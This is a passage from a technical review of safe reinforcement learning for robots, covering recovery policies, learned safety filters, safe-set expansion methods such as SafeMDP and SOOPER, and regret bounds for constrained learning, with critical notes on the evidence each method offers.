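The violations in step 1 were deliberate. In the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues started the robot in random places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. They did the same with a real surgical robot, a da Vinci Research Kit, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained a violation. This approach is reasonable when a violation means touching a 3D-printed obstacle under supervision, but nobody could collect that many examples of a rover falling off a cliff.

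Recovery RL also has a simple way to prevent the switching between policies from distorting the learning. When the recovery policy takes over, the program records the actual outcome but attributes it to the action the task policy proposed. The task policy therefore learns that proposing a risky action leads to a recovery movement, which usually brings little reward. Unlike Phan and colleagues' penalty for refused proposals, this method doesn't require predicting what the proposed action would have done. When the relabelling was removed, the robot rarely succeeded in a simulated task of lifting a block without toppling its neighbours.

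In the 2020 experiments, the main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the best of five earlier methods. On the surgical robot, which had to reach a target to within 2 mm using only an overhead camera image, it scored about three times as high as a Lagrangian method. Each method had ten runs per simulated task but only three on the real robot. Recovery RL still caused some violations, and the ratio does not account for how severe they were.

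Training before deployment mattered most. In the block-lifting task, Recovery RL did much worse without the earlier violation data, while stopping updates to the critic and recovery policy during online learning did less harm. As few as 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. But in both object-handling tasks, a purely model-free recovery policy worked much worse than one that planned with a learned model. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning made up for errors in the critic.

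The remaining violations had different causes in simulation and on the real robot. In the block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any violation. The critic had failed to detect the danger, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

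A robot can also use its past successes to avoid danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes methods that let a robot explore as long as it can probably return to states from which it has already completed the task. These methods need examples of success rather than failure, but they use a model to check that the robot can return.

### Learning to dodge moving obstacles

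Kiemel and Kröger's braking trajectories could not protect a robot arm from moving obstacles. Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues replaced braking with a backup policy that learns to dodge the obstacles (*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, 2024).

The backup policy learned by model-free reinforcement learning in a simulator, so all the collisions it learned from were simulated. Each run started with the arm and obstacles in random positions and lasted up to two seconds. The reward was higher when the arm kept its distance from obstacles and from itself, and finishing without a collision earned a bonus. After training, the backup policy stayed fixed, and other policies could learn new tasks while it protected the arm.

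Kiemel and colleagues compared two ways to decide when it should take over. The first runs a background simulation, as in Bastani's model predictive shielding, but only requires the arm to avoid collisions during the simulated steps, not to reach a safe set. The second uses a neural network trained on many earlier simulations to estimate the risk of a collision.

They first tested background simulation with a task policy that acted at random, in three simulated settings. In one, a model space station and an asteroid circled the arm on fixed paths. In another, balls flew at it from random directions. In the third, a person reached for random points without paying attention to the arm. The average times to a collision were:

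| Setting | No backup | Braking | Learned backup, looking 0.5 s ahead | Learned backup, looking 2 s ahead | Same, if the obstacles' movements are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 2.6 s | 13.9 s | 170 s | Over 2,000 s | Already known |
| Balls | 3.3 s | 21.3 s | 64 s | 160 s | 165 s |
| Person | 3.4 s | 31.9 s | 63 s | 72 s | Over 2,000 s |

Dodging clearly worked better than braking. But with the person, looking further ahead barely helped, because the simulated person reached for a different point than the actual person did. When the simulation used the right point, the average time to a collision rose from 72 s to over 2,000 s, so the main weakness was predicting what the person would do. Knowing the balls' movements made little difference, because the arm had no permanently safe place to go.

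Background simulation was also slow, taking at least twice as long as the movement itself to look 2 s ahead on a desktop computer. The risk networks needed less than a fifth of the available time, and they can account for randomness by giving a probability of collision. However, they add their own errors, and someone still has to choose a threshold. With one type of network, engineers tightened the threshold in the setting with the person so that the backup initially replaced 7.5% of actions instead of 6.5%. After training on a reaching task with the tighter threshold, the arm averaged 191 s before a collision instead of 96 s, but it reached 0.49 targets per second instead of 0.79.

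A collision every few minutes would be unacceptable near a real person. The results also varied widely with the task. With the same backup policy and type of risk network, an arm trained to drop balls into moving hoops near the person averaged over 20,000 s between collisions. Kiemel and colleagues showed that the method was fast enough for a real arm by running a reaching policy on one, but they assumed that the obstacles moved exactly as in training.

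### A learned filter that engineers can check

A neural network's decisions are hard to verify. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, make verification easier by giving the learned filter the form of a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem with a well-understood structure. At each step, the filter solves

minimise ½yᵀPy + qᵀy, subject to Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0

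where x is the robot's state and y is a short sequence of planned actions. P and q keep the first planned action close to the one that the learner proposed, and the robot carries out only that first action. In an ordinary predictive filter, engineers calculate H, W and b from a model. Yin and colleagues find them by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with penalties for breaking a limit and for changing the proposed action. The failures that shape the filter are therefore simulated.

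To check the finished filter, engineers choose a safe set with flat sides, Gx ≤ c, and assume that the robot moves according to

next state = Ax + Bu

where u is the filtered action. They then look for the worst case, which is the safe state and proposed action that would take the robot furthest outside the set. If the next state is inside the set even in this case, the robot can never leave it, because every step starts from a safe state and ends in one. Finding the exact worst case is generally hard, so Yin and colleagues propose calculating a limit on how bad it can be. If that limit is acceptable, the filter passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, and the filter may still be safe.

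This certificate depends on a model, given by A and B. The learning algorithm never uses them, but the proof does, and it holds only for a linear system that matches them. The proof also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem exactly. Yin and colleagues found that about ten approximate iterations were enough for good performance, but an engineer who wants the guarantee has to run the solver until it converges.

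In simulation, random errors were added to the commands of a standard cart-pole controller. At the highest error level, the system broke its limits in 85% of steps without a filter and in 9.6% with an ordinary neural network as the filter. With a learned quadratic program as the filter, it stayed within its limits in all 100 runs. A conventional predictive filter failed because its solver found no permitted action. The learned quadratic program also needed only about 1/36 as much computation as the conventional filter.

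However, the comparison gave the learned filter an advantage, because it trained on the simulator's full equations while the conventional filter used a simplified linear version. The 100 safe runs are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% per run, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. Yin and colleagues leave real robots and uncertain models to future work.

### FAITH on a 29-joint humanoid

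A humanoid has far too many state variables for the grid used in reachability analysis. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, learn a similar safety value from simulated experience. They define a harm function h(s), which is positive when the robot breaks a safety limit and grows with the severity of the violation. Their critic estimates the greatest harm that will occur after an action if the robot does its best to stay safe afterwards:

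Q_h(s, a) = max( h(s), min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′) )

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. This is the reachability equation with the signs reversed and no opponent. A backup policy learns which next action keeps the harm lowest, so the program does not have to compare every action. Because h measures distance from danger, the robot can also learn from near misses, but someone has to define that distance and the robot has to sense it.

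A second network serves as the filter. It adds a correction to the action that the task policy proposes, and training minimises

(size of the correction)² + λ max( 0, Q_h + δ )

where δ is a safety margin and λ is a large weight. If the proposed action is safe enough, the best correction is zero. If it is not, the filter should look for the nearest acceptable action. The task policy trains with this filter in place and receives only the ordinary reward, so it can learn to work around the corrections.

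Sometimes no safe action exists, for example because someone has pushed the robot too hard. A filter that accepts only safe actions then cannot select one. In FAITH, the second term is then positive for every possible action, so a large λ steers the robot towards the action with the lowest predicted harm, without a separate emergency mode. With perfect optimisation, the predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between any two actions. The real network only approximates this, and its predictions of harm can be wrong.

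The humanoid tests used a simulated Unitree G1 that had to follow walking commands without any part of its body entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. Without a filter, it stayed out in 80.4% of 4,096 runs. With FAITH, it stayed out in 99.95%, all but two, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. A barrier function based on a simplified model matched that safety rate but kept only 90% of the return. With a less cautious setting, the barrier function matched FAITH's return but failed about 12 times.

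In a harder test, a push at the start of each run often made it difficult for the robot to stay out of the protected area. FAITH kept the robot out in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the best barrier function and 21.5% without a filter. The one-point lead over the barrier function could be due to chance. In runs where every method failed, the robot's deepest intrusion was on average 40% shallower with FAITH than without a filter, but only 7% shallower than with the best barrier function.

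After a strong push, the robot sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. That is sensible when the aim is to protect a person, and Zhang and colleagues do not count falls as violations. But for a robot working alone on a hazardous site, a fall may put it out of action for good. Engineers would have to include falling in h, and the 99.95% figure does not measure how often the robot would then stay safe.

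Simpler tests showed how much FAITH's safety depends on training. In a simulation where it had to keep a moving object between two limits, FAITH was 100% safe when it started from recoverable states. Average safety fell to 84% when the training data left out runs controlled by the backup policy, so the critic evidently needs examples of successful recoveries as well as failures. Safety fell to almost zero when the maximum λ was a quarter of its usual value, so the method still depends on choosing a large enough penalty weight.

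All the failures that FAITH learned from happened in simulation. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the finished policy on a real G1, which regained its balance after a light push and fell away from a stack of boxes after a stronger one. They give no failure rate for the real robot and acknowledge that the controller has no formal safety guarantee.

### Fewer drops with a real robot hand

Much stronger evidence from hardware comes from Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*. Their robot hand has 16 joints and has to turn and move an object into a series of positions without dropping it. As in FAITH, a learned filter adds a correction δ to each action. The reward for each step before a drop is

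r = 1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/16)

so the filter earns most by keeping hold of the object with small corrections. The filter trains on many values of w and receives w as an input, so engineers can make it more or less cautious later without retraining it. A value of 0 lets it intervene freely, and a larger one keeps it closer to the original policy.

The policy and filter learned from drops in simulation and then ran on the real hand without further training. Chuang and colleagues tested them on 4,800 new target positions, using a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass. Half of these tests used motion-capture cameras to locate the object, and half used a depth camera on the wrist:

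| How the hand located the object | Filter | Targets reached | Drops in 1,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | No | 95.2% | 16 |
| Motion capture | Yes | 91.5% | 4 |
| Wrist camera | No | 72% | 88 |
| Wrist camera | Yes | 67% | 46 |

With motion capture, the filter cut drops by 75%. If drops are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. With the wrist camera, the benefit varied by object. The filter reduced knife drops from 22 to 4 but wineglass drops only from 51 to 40. The wineglass was also one of the two objects for which the unfiltered camera-based policy did much worse than in simulation, reaching 50% of targets instead of 84%.

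In simulation, Chuang and colleagues also compared their filter with learned reachability filters on the rubber duck. At similar drop rates of just under 5%, their filter let the hand reach 91% of targets, while the best reachability filter listed let it reach 82%. The reachability filter was also slower to run because it searched over actions at every step.

### How model-free are these methods?

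In the usual technical sense, all these methods can use model-free learning. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, recommend reachability by reinforcement learning when the system is available only as a black box, which a program can run without access to its equations. But if the black box is a simulator, engineers have already written the equations that the learning algorithm lacks.

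| Method | Where the robot experienced failure | Where a model remains |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Simulated pretraining | In the simulator |
| Recovery RL on the surgical robot | Deliberate violations on the real robot, then some during learning | None |
| Kiemel and colleagues | Simulator | In the simulator, and in the background checks if the robot uses them |
| Yin and colleagues | Simulator | In the simulator and the safety certificate |
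| FAITH | Simulator | In the simulator |
| Chuang and colleagues | Simulator | In a simulator fitted to the real hand |

Building the hand's simulator took considerable modelling. Chuang and colleagues measured a motor on a test bench, fitted a detailed model of its friction, and matched the delays in the real hand's sensors and commands. They also varied friction, mass and other properties during training. "Model-free" accurately describes how the filter learned, but it would mislead readers about what the engineers needed to know. Only the surgical robot learned without a predictive model at any stage, and it learned by touching real obstacles.

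Learning in a simulator still has practical advantages. The trained networks run quickly and can control a 29-joint humanoid. But they inherit the simulator's mistakes, which may be why *SLowRL* found that safety boundaries learned only in simulation often failed on real walking robots.

A safety critic trained in a simulator where the rover's brakes always provide 1 m/s² will make the same mistake on loose gravel as a Simplex monitor that assumes this deceleration. But if engineers discover the problem in a braking test on level gravel, they can fix the monitor by correcting one number. To fix the critic, they would have to change the simulator and retrain the critic, or let it learn from real data that include failures on gravel.

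## How can the robot safely extend what it is allowed to do?

If engineers assume the weakest braking that any soil might allow, the rover has to stay well back from the drop. Measurements might show that it can work closer, but it may not drive onto unmeasured ground. Safe-set expansion solves this in small steps. The robot starts in a small region that engineers know to be safe and takes measurements near the region's edge. It then adds a neighbouring state to the region only if even a pessimistic estimate based on those measurements meets the safety limit.

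### From one braking test to the next

Suppose the rover may drive only where its brakes deliver at least 1 m/s². A test at the edge of the known region gives 1.5 m/s² with a margin of error of 0.2, so the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 1.7. Engineers also assume a smoothness bound, which says that the available braking changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre of ground. The braking x metres further on is then at least 1.3 − 0.1x, which stays at or above 1 as far as

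x = (1.3 − 1)/0.1 = 3 m.

The rover drives 3 m and tests again. This time the estimate is 1.25, so the lower end of the interval is 1.05 and the rover gains only another 0.5 m. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 tests at this spot cuts the margin to 0.05. With the same estimate, the lower end rises to 1.2 and the rover gains 2 m instead.

Turchetta and colleagues write the rule in general form. The program may add a state s if the safe set already contains a state s′ for which

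l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h

where l(s′) is the lower end of the confidence interval, L is the smoothness bound, d is the distance between the two states and h is the safety limit. The program uses the upper end of the interval to decide where to measure. After the first test, the braking could be as high as 1.7, which would open up 7 m of ground, so more tests there might pay off. The program ignores places where even the upper end would add nothing new. Among the rest, it picks the one with the widest interval.

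All of this depends on the smoothness bound. If firm soil changes to gravel within half a metre, braking deceleration could fall from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s², and the calculation above would have allowed the rover to drive onto the gravel. A bound of 1.5 m/s² per metre would account for such a change, but it would cut the first step from 3 m to 20 cm.

### SafeOpt: tuning a controller

The same reasoning works for a controller's settings. Sui and colleagues introduced the SafeOpt algorithm for this in 2015, and *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) used it to tune a controller on a real quadrotor. Each trial gives a performance score for one combination of settings. A Gaussian process predicts the scores of untried combinations, and SafeOpt tries only those very likely to score above a safe threshold. The quadrotor's controller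 improved quickly and without human intervention.

Engineers had to supply a controller that already flew safely, if not well. They also had to choose the threshold and assume that similar settings give similar scores.

SafeOpt suits controllers with only a few settings. A PID controller, the most common type in industry, has three settings, and 20 values for each give 8,000 combinations. Ten settings would give about 10 trillion, and even a small neural network can have thousands of adjustable numbers. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) explains that such methods are restricted to simple controllers because they keep and enlarge an explicit safe set.

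### Exploring Mars terrain

A rover cannot jump to any spot that looks safe, as SafeOpt can jump to any safe combination of settings. It has to drive there and be able to get back. Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, therefore adds a state only if it meets three conditions:

- The pessimistic estimate meets the safety limit.
- The rover can reach the state in one step from the existing safe set.
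- A path back to that set exists through states that also meet the limit.

They tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 m area of Mars, with a hill that the rover could not climb and a crater that it could not leave. Each cell was 1 m square, compared with 20 m in Moldovan and Abbeel's test. The simulated rover could climb 30°, and the program set the limit at 25° to be cautious. It did not know the heights in advance and learned them from noisy measurements. Every method ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe move:

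| What the program considered | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Slope, a way back, and where measurements could enlarge the safe set (SafeMDP) | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Slope and a way back | Safe, but explored only a small part |
| Slope only | Soon had no safe path to its next target |
| A way back only | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Nothing (random moves) | Attempted an unsafe move |

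In the comparison, the rover needed both safety conditions, and it explored much faster when it aimed measurements at the edge of the safe set.

Turchetta and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. But the experiment used much narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires. For a 1% chance of failure, the theorem's formula gives a margin of more than 600 standard deviations by the 525th measurement, which would have kept the rover in its starting area. The experiment used a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations, aiming for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the terrain model to get both safety and good exploration, which would be hard on a site nobody has mapped.

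SafeMDP needs a safe starting area, a smoothness assumption, exact knowledge of where each move leads if it succeeds, and a finite list of states. The rover's state was just its position on a map of 8,400 cells. Adding 20 speeds and 20 headings would make 3.36 million states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) later gave the rover a reward to collect as well as terrain to explore, but it still used a grid, this time of 40 by 30 cells.

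### Growing a region of attraction

The danger to a balancing robot often comes from how it is moving. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) therefore expands a region of attraction, a set of states from which the current policy always brings the robot back to a target, such as standing upright. It uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most some threshold c, a robot that starts among those states never leaves them and eventually settles at the target.

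Because the model is uncertain, the program checks the highest plausible value of v after the next step. If v is 4 now and the prediction is 3.5 ± 0.3, the worst case is 3.8, which is below 4, so the state passes. With a margin of 0.6, the worst case is 4.1, and the state fails. The program repeats this check at every point on a grid, with an extra allowance for the states in between, and finds the largest c for which all the points pass. It then measures the robot's motion where the prediction is most uncertain, choosing only actions that keep the robot inside the region. It uses the new data to update the model and policy, then recalculates the region.

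Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model underestimated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the estimated region had grown but still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. As in the Mars test, the confidence intervals were narrower than the theory requires, a fixed two standard deviations for each state separately.

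The method requires a physics model, a bound on the model's errors, limits on how abruptly the motion can change, a suitable v, and an initial policy that works near the target, all in advance. The grid is manageable for a pendulum with two state variables, but its size grows exponentially with the number of variables, as in reachability analysis. The program also chooses which state to measure next, although a real pendulum has to swing to that state first. As and colleagues object that this choice requires a simulator that can start from any state.

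### SOOPER: exploring from a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL (SOOPER). Instead of listing safe states or policies, SOOPER starts with a complete policy that is safe but performs poorly, called the prior policy. This policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. A second policy learns to do better, and the prior takes over when the learner might exceed the cost budget.

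The program keeps a set of plausible models. After each episode, it fits a model with a mean prediction μₙ and an uncertainty σₙ, and it counts another model f as plausible if

|f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)| ≤ βₙσₙ(s, a)

for every state and action, where βₙ sets the width of the interval. A model also has to satisfy the same condition for every earlier episode, so the set can only shrink.

Ideally, the program would calculate the prior policy's cost under the worst plausible model. That is too hard to compute, so it uses the mean prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

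Q(s, a) = E( Σ γᵗ( cₜ + λ‖σₙ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) )

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost of taking action a and then following the prior policy. The multiplier λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is large enough, Q is at least as high as the true expected cost.

At each step, the learner keeps control only if

Cₜ + γᵗQ(sₜ, aₜ) < d

where Cₜ is the discounted cost so far in the episode and d is the budget. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode. Suppose the budget is 10 and, ignoring discounting, a car has accumulated a cost of 4. If it takes a proposed shortcut and then follows the prior, the model predicts a further cost of 3, and uncertainty adds 4. The total is 11, so the prior takes over. Once the car has more data about that part of the track, the uncertainty might add only 1. The total is then 8, and the car may take the shortcut. In this way, the set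 of permitted policies grows without the program ever having to write it down.

Like the Simplex switching rule, SOOPER lets the learner act only if a handover afterwards would still be safe, which here means that the expected cost stays within budget. Simplex can return control to the learner during a run, but SOOPER waits for the next episode.

### Learning to avoid the handover

The learner trains on runs simulated with the mean model. If the prior policy would take over during a run, the run ends there, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would go on to collect. For example, if a route earns 12 before the handover and the prior is estimated to earn 15 after it, the route is worth 27, so training favours a slightly longer route that earns 30 without a handover. Because the constraint is now part of the simulated task, an ordinary reinforcement learning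 algorithm can solve the task.

Wendl and colleagues also add a bonus for visiting uncertain states:

(λ_explore + λ_expand)‖σₙ(s, a)‖

The first weight encourages the learner to seek better rewards, and the second to gather data that will enlarge the set of safe policies, so the learner can explore and work on its task at the same time. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in two simulated tasks, the learner kept running up high costs because it received no signal during training when it triggered the prior.

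### What the SOOPER theorems guarantee

The proofs rest on four main assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution and are independent from step to step.
- Motion, reward and cost change smoothly with the state and action, at rates with known limits.
- The unknown motion belongs to a class of functions that a Gaussian process can learn, with a known bound on its complexity.
- The prior policy stays within budget under every model that is plausible at the start. With high probability, its expected future cost is also no higher than the best permitted policy's, from any state.

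The model must also be well calibrated, so that its intervals contain the true motion everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ. The last assumption in the list is demanding because the prior must drive safely from any state where the learner may hand over, not only along its usual route, and that may be a state the prior would never have entered.

Under these assumptions, the safety theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

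J_C(π̄ₙ) ≤ d for every episode n from 1 to N

where π̄ₙ is the learner combined with the handover rule. This covers every policy that the robot uses while learning, but it limits only the expected cost, which is the weakest of Brunke and colleagues' three levels of safety.

The second theorem concerns regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best permitted policy π*:

R(N) = Σ( J(π*) − J(π̄ₙ) ) ≤ O( Γ^(7/2) √N )

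The sum covers all N episodes, and Γ measures how much there is to learn about the motion from about N log N steps of data. If Γ stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would cut the bound on the average loss per episode to a tenth. But Γ grows with N, and the bound approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. Γ grows that slowly for very smooth motion but can grow faster for rougher motion, such as that of a wheel on broken ground.

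### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the physics differed from those used to train the prior. They ran each method with five random seeds and usually averaged rewards and costs over 128 runs. SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. These averages match the theorem, but they do not show how bad the worst run was.

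Further simulations tested how much SOOPER depends on its starting conditions:

- On one navigation task, three priors with different degrees of caution all led to near-optimal performance within the limit.
- SOOPER stayed within its limits when random errors of up to 0.25 disturbed motor commands that ranged from −1 to 1. The priors had trained without these errors.
- In a task where the robot had to reach a target half the usual size, learners that started from scratch failed within 200 episodes. A learner that started from a trained policy but used braking as its backup was safe, though slower than SOOPER.

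The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car, which took 60 control steps per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repeated experiments with a prior from a physics simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. In another test, the prior came from 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of real driving, and SOOPER again improved on it while staying within the limit.

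This is good evidence that the method can work on a fast robot with delays in its sensors and motors. But the car drove in a bounded arena with motion-capture cameras, and how much hitting a tyre counted depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump counted very little. The theory also assumes that the robot is reset after each episode. A rover near a cliff would need to learn without resets and to limit its probability of reaching particular states, both of which Wendl and colleagues list as open problems.

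### ActSafe: expanding first, working later

ActSafe, which shares several authors with SOOPER, also explores with a set of plausible models, but it starts from a set of safe policies. It adds a new policy π if a known safe policy π′ satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where P is the expected cost of π′ under the worst plausible model, and D limits how much more the new policy could cost. If the budget is 10 and P is 7, the program may add policies with a D of up to 3. As the robot gathers data, P falls and more policies qualify.

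ActSafe first ignores the task and chooses the safe policies that should reduce uncertainty most, then pursues reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the expected-cost budget and the final policy is close to the best reachable one. The number of episodes in the proof grows at least with the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. The theorem does not limit how badly the robot performs its task during those episodes, which gives SOOPER a practical advantage. However, Wendl and colleagues did not compare SOOPER with ActSafe in their experiments, so it is unclear how large the difference would be in practice.

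With Gaussian processes, ActSafe never violated the safety limits while exploring a simulated pendulum and cart-pole for ten episodes. A version that relied on the mean prediction violated them, which shows that ActSafe's pessimism about uncertain predictions mattered for safety, although it also reduced the final reward.

### Expanding the safe set with a better backup

A robot can also extend its safe set by learning a better way to recover. Suppose the rover is driving at 2 m/s towards a boulder. If its backup can only brake, it must start braking at least 2 m away. If the backup also learns to steer around boulders, the rover may be safe at 1.5 m, even without learning anything new about the ground.

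Backup control barrier functions extend a small base set of states that engineers have already proved safe, such as those close to upright. The full safe set contains every state from which the backup controller reaches the base set within T seconds without breaking a limit. The program checks whether a state belongs by simulating the backup controller from there, as in Bastani's model predictive shielding. It then makes the smallest change to the learner's action that satisfies the barrier condition.

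*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) describes a method that starts with hand-designed backups and trains a neural network as an additional one. A state counts as safe if any of the backups works from there, so a badly trained network adds little to the safe set but cannot shrink it. In a test on a simulated pendulum, the best position lay outside the region covered by the two hand-designed backups. After 100 episodes, the new backup had enlarged the region to include that position. No safety violations occurred during training, and the pendulum earned more reward than with the original backups alone.

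Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, which would be far too many for Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid. They first train the backup to reach the base set as quickly as possible, then keep the backup fixed while the task policy learns. On a quadrotor loop and a lane-keeping task, their method was 100% safe and outperformed every method they compared it with. However, the expansion happens before the task policy starts learning, so the robot does not extend its limits on site.

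Both methods assume that engineers know the equations of motion, and neither reduces uncertainty about the ground. On loose gravel, the enlarged set could therefore include states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure.

Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, enlarge the barrier function directly by training a neural network to learn the difference between a cautious hand-built function and one that covers more of the true safe set. The learned controller may be unsafe during training, so a separate predictive controller protects the system. They tested this on a ball balanced on a beam and on a simple system in which the controller sets the acceleration.

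### When neural networks replace the models in the proofs

A neural network does little to weaken the safety guarantee when it serves only as the backup controller, because Rabiee and Safari's program can simulate the network's actions with known equations and reject a bad one. The guarantee is much weaker when a network also predicts the robot's motion, because the program then has no independent way to check the prediction.

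SOOPER's theorem requires intervals that contain the true motion. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues instead used the disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks as the measure of uncertainty. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't bound the error. As with Gronauer and colleagues' ensemble, all the networks may make the same mistake about ground that is missing from their data. The penalty would then be small where the model is most wrong, and the program would let the learner continue.

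The size of the penalty also changes. Take a system with four state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and β = 2, and let the bounds on the cost per step and on the Gaussian process's prior variance both be 1. The theorem's formula then gives

λ = 0.99/(1 − 0.99) × (1 + √4) × 2/0.1 = 5,940.

An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would add about 590 to the predicted cost, although the true total could never exceed 100. The prior policy would take over at the first step, so the learner would never act. Wendl and colleagues therefore treat λ as an adjustable setting in their practical version. In a simulated cart-pole task, higher values kept the cost within its limit more reliably, while lower ones gave better performance. On a hazardous site, engineers would have to choose λ before they knew how wrong the model was.

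A network with random initial weights cannot predict danger, so it also needs data before it can protect the robot. For its tests with camera images in Safety Gym, ActSafe collected 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total data, without enforcing safety. Violations were much less frequent afterwards than with competing methods. But a robot running at 60 steps per second would take almost an hour to collect that many steps. ActSafe suggests collecting them under supervision in a controlled setting. SOOPER can start from a simulator or existing recordings instead, but its safety then depends on how well the prior policy performs at the real site.

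## How much learning speed does safety cost?

SOOPER and ActSafe both need a safe policy to start exploring. Theorems that guarantee zero violations in simpler settings also require one, and they show how its quality affects learning speed. Experiments with safety filters measure more directly how safety affects learning speed, and in some of them the filter made learning faster.

### Why a safe policy has to come first

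*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot with finitely many states and actions. Over K episodes of H steps each, the robot learns where its actions lead and what rewards and costs they bring. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm keeps the expected cost within a budget d in every episode. This guarantee requires the robot to start with a policy whose expected cost d₀ is strictly below d.

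Suppose a rover's episodes last 10 steps, the budget allows an average of 4 steps too close to a drop, and the starting policy averages 2. The program then works as follows:

1. It estimates costs and motion from earlier episodes and adds an allowance for error to every cost.
2. It runs the starting policy until that policy's estimated cost, including the allowance, falls below the midpoint between d₀ and d, which is 3.
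3. After that, it considers every policy whose estimated cost, including the allowance, is at most 4. It runs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

The margin d − d₀ leaves room for the allowance, which has to fall below 1 before the rover may try anything new. If the starting policy averaged 3 steps near the drop, the midpoint would be 3.5 and the allowance would have to fall below 0.5. The rover would then need about four times as many episodes, because the allowance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. With no margin, the rover could never try any policy except its starting one.

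A robot with no safe policy, like the robot at the doorway, has to choose its first action without any data. Liu and colleagues also consider a robot that knows a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but doesn't know which policy it is. For this case, a second algorithm keeps the total excess cost below a constant, no matter how long the robot learns. However, episodes below the cost limit can offset episodes above it in this total, and the constant roughly quadruples when the margin between the safe policy's cost and the limit halves.

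### What the regret bounds show

With a safe starting policy, Liu and colleagues' zero-violation algorithm has a regret of at most

R(K) ≤ Õ( H³√(S³AK) / (d − d₀) )

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. Halving the margin doubles this bound. Like SOOPER's bound, it contains the square root of the number of episodes, so the robot then needs four times as many episodes to bring the guaranteed average loss back to the same level.

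Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, reduce the bound to

R(K) ≤ Õ( H^(5/2) S√(AK) / (d − d₀) )

by making the allowances for error smaller. With 100 states and 100 steps per episode, this is 100 times lower, ignoring constants and logarithms. The margin has the same effect as before.

These are upper bounds, which limit how much reward a particular algorithm can lose. Doubling an upper bound does not mean that the robot loses twice as much. Proving that a loss is unavoidable requires a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. The lower bound that Yu and colleagues cite, of order H^(3/2)√(SAK), is for learning without safety constraints and does not contain the margin, so it cannot show whether a small margin must slow learning or only slows these algorithms.

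The upper bounds are also too loose to predict learning times. In the rover example, with 10 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.01, the rover would stay on its starting policy for more than 30 million episodes under Liu and colleagues' formulas.

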